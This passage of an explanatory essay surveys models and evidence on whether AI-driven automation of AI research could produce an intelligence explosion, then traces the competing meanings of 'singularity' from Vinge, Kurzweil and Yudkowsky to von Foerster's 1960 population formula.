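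The theorem has one weakness as a guide to danger, which is that the presence of a singularity is a poor indicator of how fast growth is. Ord compares two processes. In one, the *n*th loop takes 1/*n* of the first loop's time, and each loop multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. In the other, the *n*th loop takes 1/*n*^1.01 of the first loop's time and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. Only the second process has a singularity. But if the first loop takes a year in each, the process without a singularity takes *A* from 1 to more than 10^600 in just over two years, while the one with a singularity adds only about 69 in the first fifty. The process without a singularity would therefore be the one to concern anyone worried about losing control of AI.

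Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero in practice. Suppose each generation doubles ability, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into ten years, and ability would become infinite. But if no generation can take less than a month, generations stop getting shorter after about nine years, when ability is 17 million times its starting level. Ability then doubles once a month, which is exponential growth, and at year ten it is about 8.6 billion times its starting level.

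In Ord's rough forecast of an intelligence explosion, ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research, then super-exponentially while AI shortens the improvement loop, then exponentially again at the pace of machines, until it nears a ceiling and levels off. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### Three loops with different delays

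How long a generation takes depends on what AI is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops and gives rough estimates for each. In the table, "effective computing power" counts a gain in software efficiency as if it were extra chips.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Odds that the loop alone makes progress accelerate | Room to increase effective computing power |
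|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and ways of using trained models | Training a new model: about three months | 50% | About a trillion times |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways of making them | Fitting new technology into factories and making enough chips: many months | 65% | About a million times |
| Chip production | Builds factories and chips, with the help of robots | Building factories: years | 80% | About 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

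Davidson and his co-authors think the loop with the longest delay is also the most likely to accelerate. Software research depends on new ideas, which may get harder to find. Robots that can build every machine they need, including more robots, face less of this problem. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and output more than doubles if they also improve their own design. Scarce raw materials could slow them down, although new techniques have more than made up for such shortages in the past.

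The loops can also work together. On these estimates, software and chip technology together have a 75 per cent chance of producing acceleration, and all three loops have a 90 per cent chance. If software alone is too weak, the explosion might begin at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024 and become extremely fast only later. Alternatively, rapid progress in software might end after a thousandfold improvement and be followed by slower growth from chips. The percentages are the judgement of three people, who call them very rough and leave aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The order of the delays is much more certain, since building a factory takes longer than training a model.

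Some loops inside AI development are much shorter than three months. Fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model, can take days, and an agent might rewrite the software around itself in seconds. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. At the other extreme, developing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades.

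Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts the delay and the strength of the feedback into one model. At its centre is a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is the boost that better AI could give to further research, *χ* is the fraction of that boost that gets through testing, integration and training into a successor, and *σ* is the rate at which research gets harder. If *R* is above 1, a small extra improvement produces a larger one in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. In Jones's terms, *R* is *λ*/*β* if the whole boost reaches the successor. For example, *R* is 1.5 when *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4.

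The delay then limits how fast gains can grow. If *R* is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to speed up research, a small extra gain can grow by at most half every six months, no matter how much research people and machines do in that time. Hiring people or buying chips moves the system closer to this limit, but exceeding it requires a shorter delay or a higher *R*.

Burtsev's model also covers several laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose there are two laboratories, and a gain at either one leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large there and 0.5 times as large at the other. Each laboratory's own feedback is below the threshold of 1, but their combined feedback is 1.2. A company could therefore measure its own feedback correctly and wrongly conclude that AI progress as a whole was not amplifying itself.

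Feedback can matter a great deal even when *R* is below 1 and the feedback fades. Burtsev imagines a case in which, without any help from AI, human-level AI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With weak feedback, where *R* stays below 1 throughout, they arrive after about 21 and 74 years. In his strongest case, they arrive after 4.5 and 4.95 years. He chose the feedback strengths for illustration, so these are not forecasts.

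### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

The exponents in these models may change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of building an AI model much more than with others, which would produce a growth spurt in which progress accelerates for a while and then fades.

Suppose training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. The first time AI doubles the efficiency of that process, the total computing power needed falls by a quarter. The next doubling cuts what remains by a sixth, and the one after that by a tenth. The total never falls below half of the original amount, even if AI improves that process faster and faster. Progress speeds up again only if AI learns to improve the other process too.

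A spurt can also end because the process AI works on has little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, nobody can more than double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can easily check its results, as with making a finished model run faster. New model designs are harder to check. This is a reason to be careful about early successes, since the improvements that are easiest to automate may be among the first to run out.

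Scarce inputs can weaken the loop in a similar way. AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and if experiments and ideas are poor substitutes for each other, extra ideas help little without the chips to test them. Whether more AI ability can make up for fewer experiments is an open question. If it can't, *r* might start above 1 and fall below it as AI researchers multiply faster than chips.

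The slower feedback loop, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips, can relieve some of these shortages. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop already operates in AI companies, and it could in principle produce acceleration without any progress in algorithms.

### The use of a model that breaks down

Unlike a bottleneck, which only slows growth, a ceiling stops it. Ord lists several possible ceilings well below the limits of intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack what a system needs to learn some skills. An explosion could stop at any of these ceilings, so it might not produce a machine that knows everything or reasons perfectly.

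In Jones's equation, *A* keeps growing however large *β* is, though more and more slowly. The equation therefore can't describe growth that stops at a ceiling, unless we add something that reduces growth to zero at a certain level.

An equation that wrongly predicts infinite growth can still be an excellent approximation for almost the whole climb to the actual ceiling. For example, if *A* starts at 1 and grows according to d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with time in years, it becomes infinite after one year. Multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − *A*/1,000,000) removes the singularity and limits *A* to a million, but *A* reaches 500,000 only about seven minutes later than it does under the original equation.

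Some economists have rejected such equations because they reach infinity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a 2007 argument that a plausible model must not give infinite knowledge at any finite future date or zero knowledge at any finite past date. Only *r* = 1 meets both conditions. When *r* is 1.2, the curve in the table above reaches infinity five years after the start, and when *r* is 0.8, the curve traced backwards reaches zero five years before the start. Sandberg replies, much as Ord does to Thorstad, that a simplified model need not hold for all time. The argument is also too broad, because it would rule out diminishing returns, for which there is plenty of evidence, along with explosive growth.

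Solomonoff thought the infinity in his own equations probably showed where they stopped being valid, as infinities in science usually do. The assumption he considered most likely to fail was that the cost of computing would keep falling steadily. For decades that fall had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and nobody could be sure of the next one. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community, by then mostly artificial, would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years before the supposed infinity.

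An equation with a singularity is useful only if it fits well until shortly before the predicted date. We cannot tell from the data in advance whether it will, because Ord's conditions depend on the whole future course of growth, and measurements cover only part of it. For example, if ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that, it might look like the start of a hyperbola. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would never become infinite.

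## What measurements of AI research show

To judge whether an acceleration will last, some economists want to measure the strength of the feedback behind it. Cunningham and colleagues have worked out what that would take. In their model, research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments. More effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort. If outside inputs stay fixed, AI progress keeps accelerating when

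return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

All three factors are elasticities, and each needs its own data.

The return to research, Jones's *λ*/*β*, is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from each 1 per cent increase in research effort. During steady progress, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled every year. They base the figure for effort on staff numbers at leading companies, which grew two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips, which grew a little over threefold. Equal growth rates give a return of 1. A better estimate would require data on how much computing power has gone into training models since 2024, and on how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems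 as researchers. No public data exist on the last of these.

The response of capability to efficiency is the best measured of the three. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. Across past models, 1 per cent more training compute went with about 0.065 extra points on the index, and a doubling with about 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help as much as more computing power. They define capability as the exponential of the index, which gives an elasticity of 6.5.

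The hardest factor to measure is the response of effort to capability, which is how much more research effort a company gets when its AI systems gain one point on the index. Existing studies mostly report how much AI speeds up people's tasks, which is a different quantity. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not assign this factor a value, but calculate how large it would have to be.

### The 15 per cent threshold

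With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, the product reaches 1 when the third is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. So the loop sustains itself if one point on the index raises AI research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

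A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. If each point increases research effort by 15 per cent, that gain brings about 1 per cent more effort, which is just enough to produce the next 1 per cent gain at the same pace. If each point adds only 9 per cent, effort rises by about 0.6 per cent, and progress slows unless extra people or chips make up the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that in recent years AI has raised productivity by about 9 per cent for each point that models have gained. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

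Compounded over ten points, a gain of 15 per cent a point multiplies productivity by about 4.0, and a gain of 9 per cent multiplies it by about 2.4. Over the full 16 points, Anthropic's staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive to meet the threshold.

### How much the estimate can bear

The fourfold gain is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues say it is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in another survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4 per cent a point. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Even if staff became four times as productive, research effort would not increase fourfold, because research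 needs computing power as well as labour.

However, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If productivity had stayed flat over the first eight points and then quadrupled over the last eight, the recent figure would be 19 per cent a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think effort has been responding more strongly to capability over time, so the loop could be stronger now than their average suggests.

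The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and published estimates of that differ widely. In this table, research effort grows threefold a year and only the growth of efficiency varies. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold per index point |
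|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of model development | 13% |
| 10 times | All of model development | 7% |

With the highest of these estimates, 9 per cent a point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

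Many past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. If a company stopped adding chips, some further improvements might therefore bring little benefit. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models, rather than small ones, only because computing power kept growing. With a fixed number of chips, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of those chips.

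Research budgets offer a second way to estimate the missing factor. If a company spends its money efficiently, the share of its research budget that goes on running AI researchers shows how strongly research effort depends on them. Using older studies, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one extra index point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. For that increase to raise total research effort by 15 per cent, AI researchers would have to take up at least half of the budget. They think the actual share is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. This method therefore also suggests that the loop is below the threshold, but it doesn't show how long the loop will stay there.

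### Narrow and broad capabilities

Only some of an AI system's abilities contribute to this loop, which can run on the ability to improve algorithms alone. Cunningham and colleagues call this ability a narrow capability, and they call the abilities that produce wider economic value broad capabilities.

This means AI research can accelerate while the economy does not. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles after twelve months, then after nine, then after a little under seven. Suppose also that the first doubling adds 8 points to some measure of broad capability, the second 4.8 and the third 2.9. Although the doublings come faster, broad capability, and with it the algorithms' usefulness outside AI research, grows more slowly, by 0.67 points a month during the first doubling, 0.53 during the second and 0.43 during the third.

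Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a term to their condition for acceleration in broad capabilities. This term measures how the effect of efficiency on those capabilities changes as efficiency rises, and it is negative in this example. A lack of data could make it negative in practice. An AI system can quickly test a change to a training program, but learning to run a hospital or negotiate a contract needs evidence from outside the computer.

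Even broad capabilities take time to affect the economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. These answers are weak evidence about whether AI research is accelerating.

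AI's skill at programming may not stay separate from its skill in other fields. A system that is good only at optimising algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help them in medicine and law as much as in programming.

### What developers count

The companies' own figures mostly describe how much of the work AI does. Anthropic uses a six-level scale of automation, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level "AI collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction while people make decisions and fit the parts together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research work is at this level or above.

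One level higher, AI "leads", which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as completing work autonomously with only high-level human supervision. Claude's share of such work rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic did not find Claude fully autonomous in any measured category of research.

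That is a very fast rise, but a larger share of the work for Claude does not necessarily make research more productive. If Claude did its 26 per cent no faster than people had, and those people did no other work instead, research would be no faster than before. An average can also hide the start of runaway growth. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may take part in most research while AI leads every task in one line of it.

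As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and the number of lines each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But eight times as much code need not produce eight times as many improvements in the next model. OpenAI's research organisation reported in November that for every workday of human labour it used 5.7 workdays of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps by themselves. This figure measures the work put into research, so a day of an agent's work counts the same whether or not it leads to anything.

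According to Anthropic, about 80 per cent of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for human input, which suggests that people are becoming the bottleneck. Without the waiting, a session would take a fifth as long, if Claude could make people's decisions as well as they do.

### Two research projects without human direction

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can make such decisions. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model has seen before. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 for running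 the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with a bug in the software that ran them. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

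Poor judgement caused much of the failure. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the original authors, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have tried a different approach.

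Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A further run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, gave similar results, so the failure was not unique to Claude. Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research like this rather than on improving systems against a clear measure of success.

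Agents do better when success is easy to measure, but even then their progress can stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The returns to human labour fell much more slowly. If this is typical, buying more AI labour will not replace human researchers at a constant rate.

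There is also some evidence that models' judgement is improving. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, its Mythos Preview model did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. But choosing a good next step is easier than recognising that a whole project has failed, which gave the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues the most trouble.

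### Whether an explosion has begun

Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They define an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Chan's co-authors on the paper, published in September 2026, include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. But they cite Cunningham and colleagues for their conclusion about productivity gains, so it doesn't independently confirm the 9 per cent estimate.

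Their own calculation assumes that AI has taken over all the research. They use estimates for three areas of AI research that put *λ*/*β* between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean that progress accelerates. Averaging the underlying values gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

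These numbers are much less certain than they look, and in two of the three areas the range of plausible values extends below 1. A *λ* of 1.40 is also suspicious, since it is above Jones's maximum of 1 and means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. A possible reason, mentioned by Chan and colleagues, is that the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from chips, and *λ*/*β* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

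The calculation is also consistent with the finding that the loop is currently too weak. Today AI does only part of the research, so a gain in efficiency increases total effort only a little. Chan and colleagues assume that once AI does all of it, effort will rise in proportion to efficiency. The outcome then depends entirely on the return to research. If the return is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, even full automation gives only exponential growth.

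More recent evidence suggests that progress has already sped up. Pistillo and colleagues cite a November 2026 assessment by METR that Anthropic's internal AI systems are probably helping it improve its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. That month, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

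Progress can double in speed without a self-sustaining loop. AI could give research a large boost that does not keep growing, and more staff and chips could add to it. One would also expect narrow capabilities to improve first on well-specified tasks. To tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, one would need to know whether its progress would keep accelerating if it stopped hiring and buying chips.

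## Singularity: three meanings of one word

The word "singularity" has three common meanings, and a singularity in two of those senses could happen even if AI research never becomes self-sustaining. Yudkowsky (2007) described the three as separate schools of thought because it annoyed him that people mashed them into "Singularity paste". He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
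|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster | Technology follows smooth curves, so we can predict when inventions such as AI will arrive | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | The future after such minds exist is completely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than ours can make still smarter minds | Each improvement leads on average to more than one other of similar size, so superintelligence arrives quickly | Good, Yudkowsky |

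In his view, the core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will not change it. Under the strong horizon claim, nobody could know this, and the strong explosion claim implies that chips will improve much faster than the trend.

This conflict begins only once superhuman minds exist. Someone can, without contradiction, use a trend to predict when the first one will arrive and refuse to predict anything after that. The strong horizon and explosion claims are harder to reconcile, because "superintelligence will follow quickly" is a prediction about the period that is supposed to be unpredictable.

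The division works better for classifying claims than people. Vinge belongs to all three schools, because his 1993 essay starts from accelerating technology and explains the coming change by minds that create greater minds. In a 1998 reply to critics, he traced the word to von Neumann, though Yudkowsky mistakenly believed Vinge had coined it. In the passage from Ulam that Korotayev and LePoire quote, the singularity is a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The passage combines acceleration with a break in history, and doesn't mention self-improving machines.

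### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil set out his argument in a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, and developed it in *The Singularity Is Near*. In outline, it runs:

1. Evolution, whether of living things or of technology, uses the products of one stage to create the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's.
2. Progress therefore speeds up, and measures such as computing power per dollar grow exponentially.
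3. As a technology becomes more useful, people put more money and effort into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.
4. Any single method eventually nears its limits, and its progress levels off in an S-shaped curve.
5. By then people are looking for a replacement, which begins an S-curve of its own, so the overall trend continues.

His main example is computing, which moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Over a decade, those rates multiply computing power per dollar by about 10, 32 and 1,000 respectively. An introductory page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gives internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans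 as further examples of exponential progress.

This acceleration does not require an intelligence explosion. The engineers who replaced vacuum tubes with transistors had better tools and more knowledge than those who had built the tubes, but they did not need to be cleverer. Acceleration could continue as long as people kept finding new methods, even if no machine ever designed its own successor.

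The fifth step is the weakest. Demand for a replacement doesn't guarantee that one exists, which is why Solomonoff worried about what would follow integrated circuits. The third step has a limit too, because spending on a technology can't grow faster than the economy forever.

It is also unclear what is accelerating. Kurzweil expected the rate of progress to double every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The total is right if the first decade brings 20 years' worth, the second 40, and so on. But nobody has a unit for progress across all technology, and computing power per dollar measures only one part of it.

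Kurzweil's two best-known dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. Bostrom (2009) notes that Kurzweil bases his forecast on exponential trends in several areas of high technology. In 2005, Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the non-biological intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. The is no break in the growth curve at 2045, so the date depends on the threshold he chose. If computing power doubles every year, a threshold of a million times would have put the singularity about ten years earlier.

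In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates. He expects people to connect their brains to computers in the cloud, multiplying their computing power by a factor of millions, and he calls this merger the Singularity. He does not mean that anything becomes infinite. In the 2005 book, he considered an equation in which knowledge reaches infinity at a definite date, but found this hard to imagine with finite matter and energy. He thought doubly exponential growth, which is finite at every date, matched the trends better.

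Yudkowsky's objection to extending curves past the arrival of superhuman minds bears on the sixteen years between Kurzweil's dates, 2029 and 2045. If machines match human researchers in 2029 and can run in large numbers, technology should improve faster than a trend based on human research predicts. The past trend reflects how fast companies could hire and train people, and they could copy AI researchers much faster. Even if Kurzweil's law already allows for more research effort, as a defender could reply, defending 2045 requires a reason why this much extra labour would only keep the old trend going.

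### Vinge's prediction horizon

Vinge chose the word "singularity" for what it implies about knowledge. He explained that in mathematical models it suggests a place where a smooth, simple description fails and a more complicated one is needed. He did not mean that anything would become infinite, and he admitted that the suggestion of infinity was probably the term's greatest weakness.

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. In his replies, Vinge reduced the concept to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress qualitatively harder to understand than past advances.

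The second point starts from the fact that human minds have produced all progress so far. We can say something about how future people would use a new technology because they would think much as we do. A greater mind would notice options that we miss. To predict its choice in detail, we would have to find those options and judge them as well as it does, which would make us as intelligent as it is. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who always knew where it would move could play as well as it did.

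This argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion either. In *The coming technological Singularity*, a magazine version of his essay, Vinge (1993) includes biology and close links between people and computers among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. If biologists produced one generation of people far more intelligent than anyone alive, and nobody could ever improve on them, there would be no runaway growth, but the rest of us would still struggle to foresee what they would do.

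Vinge also left the speed of the change out of his definition. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the idea on a mailing list, he ranked a very sudden rise past human intelligence as the most likely outcome and no singularity as the second most likely, because people might never learn to manage very complex software. Hanson complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

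Chess is a good test of how much Vinge's argument proves. Suppose a club player faces a grandmaster rated 1,200 points higher, so the odds against the club player are about a thousand to one. She cannot predict most of the grandmaster's moves, but she can be almost certain that she will lose. The result is much easier to predict than in a game between equals. She also knows that the bishops will stay on their diagonals, because a stronger player has to follow the same rules.

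She can predict the result only because she knows that the grandmaster wants to win. If he might be trying to lose, or to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern, knowing how skilled he is would help her much less in predicting how the game will end. So if we could not predict the results of a superhuman mind's actions, this might be mainly because we did not know its goals.

In the 1998 debate, Bostrom considered unpredictability a very strong claim, because it means that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible, not merely that we lack it now. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since no action would have foreseeable effects. Bostrom thought he could make several predictions with reasonable confidence. A superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several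 superintelligences competed, we could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. Since people would create the first superintelligences, they could influence the machines' values, which would determine what the world came to look like.

He conceded that someone who knew these values might still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would satisfy them best, or to imagine living in such a world. He also acknowledged that a serious mistake could give a machine values that nobody intended. His predictions therefore depend on conditions that may not hold, but they are enough to refute the claim that we can know nothing.

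Hal Finney argued that we might predict some behaviour of superhuman minds with a cruder kind of model. Butterflies do not understand people, but they avoid us as they avoid other large animals, and this often works. However, their model does not prepare them for insecticide, and a crude model of superhuman minds could likewise be right most of the time but miss what matters most.

Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher minds in general terms. He had also come to find it more plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person, but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition. He still supported the strong claim on intuition, and called the mild one, that progress would be less knowable than in the past, "still very credible". Only the mild claim is consistent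 with the chess example, and it still allows some forecasts. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* points out that we can expect profound changes without knowing what they will be.

### Event, period or limit of knowledge

Accelerating change has no obvious beginning or end. Kurzweil defined the singularity in 2005 as a future period of extremely rapid change, but in 2024 he called the merger of people and AI an event. He also holds that technology has been accelerating for as long as it has existed. Whether that acceleration already amounts to a singularity depends on how much change is required, and the theory includes no threshold.

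An intelligence explosion is also a process, though a single event might start it, such as the completion of the first machine that can design a better one. It could begin without anyone being sure that it had, because the early gains might instead come from a feedback loop that will soon fade.

A prediction horizon is a limit of knowledge, so it depends on whose knowledge we mean. In the mailing-list debate, Mike Lorrey argued that the singularity is always in the future, because people can see further ahead as they become more intelligent, and so the horizon retreats. By the same reasoning, internet users in 1998 were already past the singularity from the point of view of someone who knew no modern technology. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see a horizon. But he expected a change at least as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and doubted that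 the same person would still exist after it. Similarly, it seemed wrong to him to describe a child as an embryo that had seen further, even though a child develops from an embryo.

Damien Sullivan, another participant, thought the singularity had already happened, at least in terms of superhuman achievements. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, but companies can build them because language, money, writing and law let large numbers of people work together. This is a good reason to count organisations as superhuman in what they can do, but a weaker reason to think they have made the future impossible to foresee, since humans still make the decisions.

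Vinge also allowed for a singularity that nobody recognises. People might live alongside a superhuman intelligence and take it for another force of nature.

Some uses of the word don't fit these three senses. Alexey Potapov, for example, defines the singularity in terms of metasystem transitions. An older definition made it the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. Yudkowsky objected that this definition gives no argument for why such a moment would matter. Korotayev and LePoire describe a similar turning point, but they also predict a long slowdown.

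### How people use the word now

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* credits Vinge and Kurzweil with making the idea of a singularity popular. Bostrom thought people used the word "singularity" in too many confused senses, so he replaced it with more precise terms, though few others have done the same.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, mixes all three senses in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025. It begins by saying that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Vinge's horizon is a point beyond which we can't make forecasts, but Altman expects systems that can work out new insights in 2026 and robots that can do tasks in the real world in 2027. His event horizon is closer to a point of no return, like the boundary of a black hole.

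"Takeoff" is a term from the intelligence explosion account, and Altman describes the help that AI gives to AI researchers as a larval form of recursive self-improvement. But he also writes that the singularity happens bit by bit, along a smooth curve of exponential progress that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is accelerating change. An exponential curve looks the same from every point along it, in 1925 as much as in 2025, so its shape gives no reason to think that anything began in 2025.

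Ord (2026) uses "singularity" only for a finite-time singularity, which Cunningham and colleagues call an intelligence explosion. He says futurists apply the word to various pivotal moments, often with "an almost mystical undertone", and he isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Kurzweil's Singularity doesn't fit Ord's definition, because doubly exponential growth doesn't reach infinity in a finite time.

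## Whether history follows a curve towards a singularity

In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois published a formula for world population with a finite-time singularity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date now past. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted the formula to 24 estimates of how many people were alive at various times between the birth of Christ and 1958. It is

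*N* = 179 billion / *τ*^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *τ* is the number of years left until the singularity. In 1960 there were just under 67 years left, so the formula gives 2.8 billion people, when the world had about 3 billion. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion, and the actual figure was about 5.3 billion. For 2020, with less than seven years left, it gives 26.6 billion, more than three times the actual 7.8 billion.

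The formula also requires the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. The actual growth rate peaked at about 2 per cent in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1 per cent.

This did not show in the total for decades. Population was already above the curve in 1960 and for some years grew faster than the formula required. In 1987, Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who found that population began to lag behind the forecast only around 1993.

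The trend broke because people had fewer children. Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, attributes the change to rising incomes, more schooling and the move to cities. The average number of children per woman is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues had wanted families to be smaller. They thought technology would keep feeding everyone, so our descendants would be "squeezed to death" before they starved, and they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold population steady by keeping families to a little over two children. They probably didn't expect the population to become infinite either. *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung, points out that the chosen day was von Foerster's 115th birthday.

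### More people, more ideas

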